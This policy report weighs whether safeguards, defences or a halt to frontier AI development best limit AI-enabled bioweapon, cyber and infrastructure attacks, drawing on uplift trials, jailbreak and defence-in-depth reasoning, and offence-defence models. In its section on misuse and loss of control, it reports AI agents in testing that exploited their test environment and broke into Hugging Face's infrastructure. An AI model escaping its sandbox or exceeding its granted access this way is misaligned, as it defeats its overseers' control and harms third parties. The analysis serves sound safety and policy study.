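# AI-enabled biological, cyber and infrastructure attacks: whether safeguards can contain them or development must stop

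## The attacks in question and the proposed remedies

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks can also help people who want to do harm. Most of the discussion concerns three kinds of attack: making and releasing a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, and disrupting banks, power grids and water systems. AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. People disagree about whether safeguards, testing and stronger defences can keep the danger acceptable, or whether only ending the development of more capable systems can.

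The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. An unchanged model can therefore stop counting as a frontier model once more capable ones appear. Misuse means a person deliberately using such a system to cause harm. An AI system that breaks into a computer without being told to is a different problem, with partly different remedies.

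### Three kinds of attack

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. (The report draws on more than 100 experts, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so it is a better guide to definitions and mechanisms than to what the newest models can do.) Toxins and many pathogens harm only the people they reach directly. A pathogen that passes from person to person is far worse, because it keeps spreading without further action by the attacker, who cannot stop it.

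The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, wrote a fictional scenario in which a splinter group uses AI tools to develop a dangerous respiratory virus. As retold in *60 مليون وفاة في سيناريو افتراضي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, about 10,000 people die in the first weeks. After more than a year the toll has passed 60 million, even though researchers in the story have found a vaccine with AI's help. The researchers who presented these figures stressed that they are not a forecast. But the timing is realistic for a contagious agent, with nearly all the deaths coming long after the attacker has acted.

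Software is easier to fix, because a vendor that learns of a flaw can write a patch (a correction to the program) and send it to every customer. But Mark Molyneux of the data-protection firm Commvault says in ITPro's *AI risk decoded* that weaknesses that once took weeks or months to find could now surface much faster, and attackers may exploit them before firms have patched. A patch also protects only those who install it. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that in August 2026 leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of other organisations in an open letter warning that hospitals and public institutions still rely on outdated software and may have only months to fix it.

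Attacks on power and water systems are usually cyberattacks that have physical effects. They target operational technology, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and substations. Software patches are only a partial remedy. Operators keep this equipment for decades and cannot always stop it to update it, and if an attacker wrecks a large transformer, customers wait while the utility orders a replacement, has it shipped and installs it. Banks belong in the same group because so much depends on them, although they do not run this kind of equipment. A bank can restore its ledgers from a clean copy, but it is harder to recover stolen money or regain the confidence of depositors who could not reach their money.

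In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours worries most about bioweapons. It judges that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come close to causing human extinction unless it led to something else, such as a nuclear launch. Ranking the attacks by harm already done, rather than by worst case, gives a different order. The World Internet Conference lists crime and damage to critical systems among the risks that have already caused real harm, and describes catastrophic risks as ones whose triggers are not yet well understood.

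The same report bases the response on how reversible the harm is. For harms that are frequent and spread fast, it prioritizes prompt containment. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing a model before release, with limits set in advance and the means to shut the system down. By that reasoning, preventing a contagious pathogen would justify almost any sacrifice, an ordinary network intrusion would call for quick repair, and a wrecked substation would call for something in between.

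### From intent to recovery

An attack has to pass through several stages, and defenders can stop it or limit its harm at each one. The table outlines these stages. Most of the defences in the last column come from examples collected by Bengio and colleagues.

| Stage | Biological attack | Cyber or infrastructure attack | What can act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person or group decides to cause disease | A person or group decides to steal, extort or disrupt | Policing and deterrence |
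| Knowledge | Learning the methods and solving problems as they arise | Choosing a target and finding its weaknesses | Safeguards on the AI model; restricted access to it; limits on building more capable ones |
| Materials or access | Equipment, regulated materials, synthetic DNA | A way in, such as an unpatched flaw or a stolen password | Checks by DNA suppliers; patching and stronger log-ins |
| Execution | Producing and releasing the agent | Moving through the network and running malicious code | Laboratory security; monitoring of AI accounts; walls between parts of a network |
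| Damage | Infection and spread | Lost data, outages, broken equipment | Early detection and quarantine; automatic shutdown and backup systems |
| Recovery | Treating the sick and vaccinating the rest | Restoring data, repairing or replacing equipment | Medical stockpiles; offline backups; spare parts |

AI can help more with some of these stages than with others. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a capable model can in principle help with the reconnaissance, the break-in and the execution. At the third stage of a biological attack, however, someone has to obtain materials and work with them by hand. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how much protection this gives. Some argue that acquiring equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures would still be too hard for most novices. Others answer that models can now supply some of the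 tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up only in the lab, which lowers this barrier.

Synthesis screening applies at the materials stage, where DNA suppliers check what sequence was ordered and who ordered it. The check works the same way whether the customer learned the method from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model, so it is useful even if all model safeguards fail. It does not cover orders placed with suppliers that decline to take part.

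How much AI is to blame for an attack depends on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other resources they already have, such as the internet. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 15% complete it with an AI model, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Measuring uplift for weapons is difficult because a realistic experiment could itself break national security law or the treaty that bans biological weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to infer from the results how much AI would help someone make a real weapon.

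### Closed models, open-weight models and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone who has them can run the model. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls or authorises, so the developer can filter every request, record it and cut off the user. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them in private and alter them.

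Bengio and colleagues list several benefits of releasing a model's weights: researchers with little money can study the model, speakers of neglected languages can adapt it, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company. But a user with some skill can train the safeguards away, nobody can see what that user then does, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same result, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

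Open-weight models also limit how long any protection that depends on a closed model can last. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that capabilities generally reach open-weight models less than a year after they first appear in closed frontier models. This delay, called the diffusion lag, gives defenders a temporary warning period.

A safeguard is a measure built into or around a model to stop it from helping with harm. The AI companies' industry body sorts the options into five families in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Developers can:

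- limit what the model knows, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data;
- train it to refuse harmful requests;
- run separate programs that watch its inputs and outputs and step in;
- restrict who may use it and for what;
- give information and tools to outside defenders.

Much of the dangerous knowledge that developers might remove from a model is also useful. Data on pathogens, for example, help with vaccines. Although removal sounds like the most final of these remedies, a model may piece together what its developers took out.

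Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most requests in a risk area, and universal jailbreaks are more serious because an attacker has to find only one. Developers therefore favour defence in depth, which uses several protective layers that an attacker must all get past. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through, but if all three fail on the same attempts, one in ten does. You can judge little from the number of layers without knowing whether they share a weakness.

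Developers decide when to add these layers using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In the procedure the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer first tests whether the model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on with training or release. The first step has not always given a clear answer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra protection against biological misuse because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, they could not show that the models fell below the threshold. This rule is cautious, but it means that developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed the threshold when they are uncertain whether it has.

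### The range of remedies

The proposed remedies range from light to drastic. Safeguards on the model are among the lightest, since everyone can still use it for ordinary purposes. Restricted access goes further by limiting the most dangerous functions, or the whole model, to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Defences outside the model, such as patching, synthesis screening and vaccine stockpiles, do not restrict AI but give attackers less to gain from misusing it.

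The other remedies act on development itself. A slowdown deliberately reduces its pace. A conditional pause stops particular work when a stated condition arises, such as a model crossing a threshold before its safeguards are ready, and ends when the developer has met the condition for resuming. OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026 when it dropped its plans for GPT-6.1 Astra because, as ITPro reports, the model had become harder to monitor. A halt temporarily or permanently ends the training of models more capable than existing ones. A permanent ban is the extreme case, a halt written into law with no date or condition for starting again.

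Technical safeguards and a halt to AI development overlap as remedies. A halt stops new capabilities but leaves existing ones in place, including every open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so someone who wants a halt still needs patched software and screened DNA orders. Someone who relies on safeguards has usually accepted a conditional pause in effect, because a threshold would be pointless if crossing it had no consequence. 80,000 Hours argues that reducing misuse does not necessarily require stopping AI development, provided safeguards keep pace with capabilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* attaches the same condition to its short case for safeguards. The two sides disagree about what should happen if safeguards fall behind, which neither statement settles.

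Many people in the debate propose combining a slowdown with safeguards. Bengio wants to slow the most advanced systems so that society has time to prepare its protections, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED feature. In the same article, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects that attackers may have a temporary advantage in the next few years while defenders adapt. If he is right that the advantage is temporary, a slowdown would be worthwhile, and its sensible length would depend on how fast defenders can use the extra time. Blanchette and Vaast, in *Cyber attacks?*, also want slower capability gains together with better testing and governance.

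### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person intends the harm. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. There is a wide range of cases between misuse and loss of control, in which systems act against their developers' intentions but people can still stop them.

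The best-known incident of 2026 falls in that middle ground. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) when they exploited flaws in their test environment and got into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No criminal had asked them to. Yet Rai puts the case first in an article whose headline is about AI misuse. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) has a headline about agents acting on their own, but its summary begins with bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. Blanchette and Vaast cite the same breach in connection with a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

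The confusion is understandable. An agent that can find its own way into a company's network could do the same for a thief, so one incident can raise both fears. Some remedies also apply to both problems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs can catch either one. A halt would hold back new dangers of both kinds. Even careful taxonomies blur the distinction when they reach the most severe risks. The World Internet Conference gives criminal misuse its own category but lists the spread of dangerous capabilities beside loss of control under catastrophic risks.

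Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the debate over whether agents have motives of their own has drawn attention away from the plainer danger of people using them as tools, since software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. That seems right, but confusing the two dangers also causes a practical problem, because they need different safeguards. Identity checks on customers cannot stop an agent that goes astray inside its developer's own test, nor can a better-sealed test environment stop a criminal with a downloaded model. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that AI agents can break into real systems, but much weaker evidence that a criminal could have got a closed model to do the same work with its safeguards switched on.

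## The arguments for safeguards and for a halt

The case that only a halt will work has five premises:

1. Frontier models give attackers real uplift.
2. Safeguards on closed models fail against determined attackers.
3. The same capability soon reaches models that have no safeguards.
4. Defences elsewhere, such as software patches, DNA screening and vaccines, cannot keep up.
5. Governments can enforce a halt, and a halt would prevent the harm.

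Only one of the second and third premises, weak safeguards and fast diffusion, has to be true for the argument to hold, because either one leaves an attacker with a capable model and nothing to restrain its use. The other premises must all be true. If models give attackers little help, a halt would prevent little. If defences keep up, attackers can do little damage even with that help. And if some developers ignore the halt, or existing models are already dangerous enough, everyone gives up the benefits of better AI and the attacks happen anyway.

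This argument for a halt depends on how much help today's models already give an attacker. If they give him all he needs, a halt comes too late, and if they give almost none, the case rests on a forecast about models that nobody has built. A halt would do most good in between, when existing models give him slightly too little help and the next ones would give him enough. There is some evidence that biology was in that position in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the lead author of a plan from RAND, an American research organisation, who said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

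Someone can accept most of the case for alarm without supporting a halt. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner sets out a similar argument: AI could make hugely harmful attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, society cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. She thinks this is basically right, but rejects the conclusion that only strict, indefinite limits on access to such models will manage the danger.

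Later sections test the five premises against trials, attack records and experiments. The replies to these premises are arguments rather than findings, and some include substantial concessions.

### How the other side answers

Sceptics about uplift stress the practical difficulty of making, storing and spreading a biological weapon. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), they also point out that no major biological attack has occurred in recent decades despite constant warnings. That record is reassuring, but most of it predates AI models that could have helped an attacker, and it has no bearing on cyberattacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that some of AI's largest and earliest effects may come in cyber conflict, because of the tight feedback loop between training an AI system and applying it there. Uplift is therefore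 more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological ones.

Defenders of safeguards can argue that they are useful even if some attackers can defeat them. A safeguard that takes a month to defeat still delays the attacker, and on a closed model each failed attempt can leave a record that leads to an account ban or an arrest. A determined attacker may put up with this, but many would-be attackers are neither determined nor skilled, and stopping only them still prevents attacks.

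Hardly anyone disputes that capabilities spread, but people disagree about what can be done before they do. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and admits that it may be too short if AI advances very quickly. A few months is long enough to patch a widely used program, but probably not to replace a water utility's control equipment or build a vaccine factory.

Enforcement is harder to assess, because a halt and a limit on misuse have different targets. Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which are the most capable systems at any time, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Training a frontier model currently takes a world-class computing cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so governments have something large to look for. But once a developer has reached a level of ability, the cost of reproducing it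 falls dramatically. She says a task that needed such a cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A halt on frontier training is thus easier to police than a ban on dangerous models in general, but a terrorist could use any model good enough for an attack, even one behind the frontier.

The two sides disagree most about the remaining premise, that defences elsewhere cannot keep up. If it is false, weak safeguards and porous borders matter much less.

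### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for drastic prevention. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it could not un-invent one if it did.

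He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. If a bomb had been that easy to make, neither secrecy nor a ban on the ingredients would have worked, because other scientists would have rediscovered the method and the ingredients are everywhere.

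Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The 60 million deaths in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fictional pandemic, under 1% of the world's population, would fall far short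 of the death threshold.

A technology can reach this bar by being very easy to use or very destructive. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could instead make a biological agent in that year that could kill billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years, because just one group has to succeed. Deterrence does not help against people who are willing to die. Halving the number of such people might cut this risk by only 5 or 10%, since in many scenarios half as many would still be enough.

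Bostrom calls a general end to technological development "exceedingly unpromising", though his argument may sound like a case for halting dangerous research. He thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does allow limited curtailments, for example of laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bombs easier to build while cutting the price of nuclear energy only slightly. He also endorses differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A halt to frontier AI is narrower than giving up technology in general but much broader than giving up one enrichment method. The same general-purpose model may help with pathogens, vaccines and software repair, so it is hard to slow only the dangerous part.

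Bostrom turns to policing and global governance for general protection. In one thought experiment, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that surveillance could entrench a despotic government, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth it. Someone who favours a halt can point out that inspecting large data centres intrudes on far fewer people than watching everybody.

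His point about timing also supports the case for a halt. International agreements can take decades, but people could need protection from a vulnerability within hours or days of noticing it. If so, waiting for conclusive evidence is risky. But that reasoning applies to any technology that might be a black ball, so it cannot show that the next frontier model is one.

The economist Robin Hanson objected before the paper's journal publication that he had yet to see a data series in which small groups do more damage over time with guns, germs, hacking or similar means (Hanson 2018, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*). He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases produces bad policy. The missing trend is a good objection to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows for a long safe period before a sudden disaster. That allowance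 also makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### When both sides get better tools

Bostrom worries most about cases where protection is much harder to develop than destruction. Whether cyberattacks are such a case depends on what happens when attackers and defenders improve together. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes as both sides invest more.

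Their cyber model concerns zero-days, flaws in software that its developers and users do not know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough effort to find D. Each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so as long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of useful flaws is:

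A × (N − D) / N

When attackers and defenders increase their efforts to find software flaws equally, the extra effort first helps the attacker and then helps the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, if a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender missed, because the two sides will rarely find the same one. If each side finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. This falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds ten, because the defender has then found every flaw.

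The pattern does not hold everywhere. It appears if a fully protected point is safe, the defender can eventually protect every point, and the attacker can exploit gaps before then. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a ship fired too many at once. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target. On average, five attacking missiles get past if each side fires ten, and fifty get past if each side fires 100, so doubling both sides' budgets doubles the damage.

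If better AI tools have the same effect as extra effort by both sides, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect them to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, other things being equal. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But programmers constantly add new flaws, which the simple model leaves out, so the long-run advantage depends on defenders finding flaws faster than programmers add them.

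The model fits a hospital or a small water company less well, because it counts only unknown flaws and assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, even if nobody installs the patch. It also assumes that defenders can match their attackers' budgets, which may be true of a large software company but not of a small utility. Theory has also not settled whether cyber conflict in general favours attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments from the literature for each side.

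### Why biology may favour the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. RAND researchers took up the subject in a 2025 report, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which is not specifically about AI. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises its five asymmetries, four of which favour the attacker:

- Pathogens multiply exponentially, while vaccines have to go through discovery, testing, approval and manufacture.
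- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against one costs billions.
- More than 1,500 human pathogens are known, and an attacker needs only one.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure by the defence could be catastrophic.

The fifth favours defenders, who have more money and better facilities and can work openly. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that advantage.

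The point about failure seems overstated, because a failed plot can end in arrest and defenders have several chances to stop an attack between the first order of materials and the last infection. The number of pathogens is a more serious problem, because defenders who prepare one vaccine at a time can never cover them all, or reach what Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation. Defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as disinfecting indoor air, might avoid this problem. Much of the disagreement about biology is therefore about whether society can build such defences in time.

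Experience with COVID-19 is not encouraging. RAND's *The New Bioweapons* attributes the pandemic's relatively modest death toll mainly to the virus's modest lethality, not to society's control of it. By the end of 2022, three in four Americans had caught it at least once. After China lifted its restrictions that December, over a billion people there caught it within six weeks. This implies that the restrictions had been keeping the virus from most of the population, although few countries would tolerate such restrictions for long.

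*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* quotes Anthropic's Amodei, who sees the same asymmetry between attack and defence in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. A halt would delay that technology if it depends on more capable AI.

### Defence downstream of the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the pessimism about safeguards but still oppose drastic limits on AI. They argue that training a model to refuse misuse is inherently brittle, because whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so a model can't refuse all such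 requests without denying honest customers a useful tool, or accept them all without helping thieves.

They conclude that the main defences belong where an attacker has to use what the model produced. For phishing, that means email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training. For biology, they would concentrate on the procurement of materials and on screening.

The phishing example may not generalise to weapons. A persuasive email looks innocent on its own, but some requests for help with a weapon do not, and a model can refuse those without knowing anything else about the customer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards make misuse harder for casual attackers. Their argument supports relying mainly on other defences against everyday misuse, but it gives less reason to neglect safeguards against the rarest and worst kinds.

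They also warn that restricting AI development could backfire, because defenders would lose tools for finding flaws while motivated adversaries trained their own. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, offers a precedent. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they became core defensive tools. The essay also acknowledges that attackers can cause harm without waiting for a company to reorganise around AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The history it draws on included a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. A society can absorb and learn from attacks that interrupt online shopping for a few days, but it could not treat the release of a contagious pathogen the same way.

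### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a catastrophic attack with AI's help, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if nothing stops them. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average.

Safeguards on the AI model, checks on materials, and detection before release add three layers of defence. If each stops 90% of attempts and they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, and the expected number falls to 0.0001 a year. An attacker who uses a model without safeguards faces only the other two layers, which let through one attempt in 100. If 20% of attackers do this, they add 0.0002 a year to the 0.00008 from the others, for a total of 0.00028. If all attackers do, the total is 0.001.

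| Situation | Expected attacks a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Three independent layers | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 20% of attackers use a model without safeguards | 0.00028 | About 3,600 years |
| All attackers use a model without safeguards | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| One attacker in 100 can beat all three layers | About 0.0011 | About 900 years |
| All three layers fail on the same attempts | 0.01 | 100 years |

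The last two rows drop the assumption that the layers fail independently, although each layer still stops 90% of attempts overall. Real attackers differ in skill, and someone who can defeat a model's safeguards may also be better at evading a DNA supplier's checks. A single attacker who can beat every layer contributes 0.001 attacks a year, ten times the total from all 100 attackers when the layers are independent. If the layers always fail together, losing the model's safeguards makes no difference, because they stopped only attackers whom the other layers would also have stopped.

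A halt keeps the starting figure at 0.1 but does not reduce it. If the next generation of models raised each attacker's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, every figure in the table would be ten times higher. A halt would prevent that increase, averting 0.0009 attacks a year if the three layers are independent and 0.09, a hundred times as many, if they always fail together. People who distrust layered defences therefore have much more reason to want a halt, even if they agree with others about how dangerous the models are.

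The risk could still grow during a halt. If training of models more capable than existing ones stopped, other developers could still catch up with the frontier, so the share of attackers using a model without safeguards could rise from 20% to 100%. Defenders would also lose any help from the next models. If those models helped each of the two outside layers stop 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the expected number would be 0.00001 a year even with attackers ten times as capable. That is a tenth of the figure under a halt with three independent layers. If the outside layers stayed at 90%, the expected number would be 0.001, ten times the figure under a halt.

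## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

In the invented example above, new models might make each attacker ten times as likely to succeed. Some real evidence now exists on the size of that effect in biology, but it comes from harmless stand-ins for weapons work and mostly from models over a year old. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of novices at a laboratory bench and found no significant benefit from AI. A comparison on computer tasks, published the same month, found a large benefit.

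### A trial at the laboratory bench

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025. They ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the AI group faced fewer restrictions than ordinary customers.

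Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three formed the core sequence, which represents the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

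Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Active Site warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, a gap that a trial of this size would very probably detect. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

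Results on the individual tasks hint that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider, 79.7% to 62.5%, and met the standard. The researchers also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps come in sequence and someone who drops out early in a task also counts as missing every later step.

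### What an estimate of 1.4 times allows

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). A value of 1 would mean that AI makes no difference.

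Suppose that 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone. With AI, the central estimate is about 28, with an interval from about 15 to about 52. So AI might mislead some people and slightly lower the number who succeed, might make no difference, or might more than double that number. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The trial neither proves that AI gives novices no help nor establishes a 1.4-fold gain. The interval makes a very large effect, such as a tenfold one, unlikely on a single task with those AI models.

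A result for one task does not show how much AI would help with a whole attack. Small gains might compound over a long series of steps, or one step that AI cannot help with might stop nearly everyone. Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Real novices would have a harder time on all three counts. However, participants could not study outside the sessions, and a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

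Repeating the trial with newer models is slow. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, reports that it took four people more than a year of dedicated effort. Developers release several generations of models in that time, so when a bench trial is published, its readers have almost always stopped using the models tested.

### Larger gains on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also compared novices with and without AI, using models from much the same period, but their study involved no laboratory work. Participants worked through eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biological weapons, some of which required programming. Those with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

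Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. Their odds of being right rose about fourfold because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. This is a big improvement, unlike the near-tie in the laboratory, but novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

Novices with AI outscored experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests for which there were expert scores. The comparison may have favored the novices, because they had ample time, up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small. Ten participants without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the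 long programming tasks.

The models often did better without a human. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Some participants evidently had a better answer available than the one they submitted. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, which weakens the hope that an amateur's poor judgement will limit the damage. As people get used to these tools, the gap between how well the models perform alone and how well users perform with them may narrow even if the models do not improve.

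One reason AI helps so much with tests on a computer and so little at a laboratory bench is that a test supplies the question. A novice in a laboratory may not know that a cloudy flask is a problem, let alone how to describe it. A mistake on a test also affects only one answer, whereas a poor choice of materials in a laboratory can waste a week and block every step that depends on it.

How much AI appears to help also depends on the internet group's other resources. Ordinary web searches barely helped people answer the hard written questions, so AI had plenty of room to help. But these resources were enough for over half the internet group to keep cells alive, and both groups in the bench trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. People may learn that kind of work better by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

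Zhang and colleagues had a similar result in the one set of problems where they found no gain from AI. They had given everyone the key scientific paper, and people without AI scored 58.2% while people with it scored 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people had already got from the paper much of the help AI would have given them, though they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

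Older experiments with written tasks had found much smaller effects. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in the accuracy of their answers about making biological threats. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. The gap between older and newer results is probably due in part to the much stronger models of 2025, but the tasks also differed, and Chan and colleagues caution against comparing such estimates directly.

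### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers concluded from the bench result that a lack of tacit knowledge had held the novices back. If so, better chatbots will not solve the problem quickly. But the AI group might also have failed because the AI gave them wrong information, a problem that would shrink with each new model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) goes back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. The analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, concentrates on the DNA assembly task, the only one in which the AI group had a lower final success rate than the internet group. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them. A model with enough information should have been able to make both choices.

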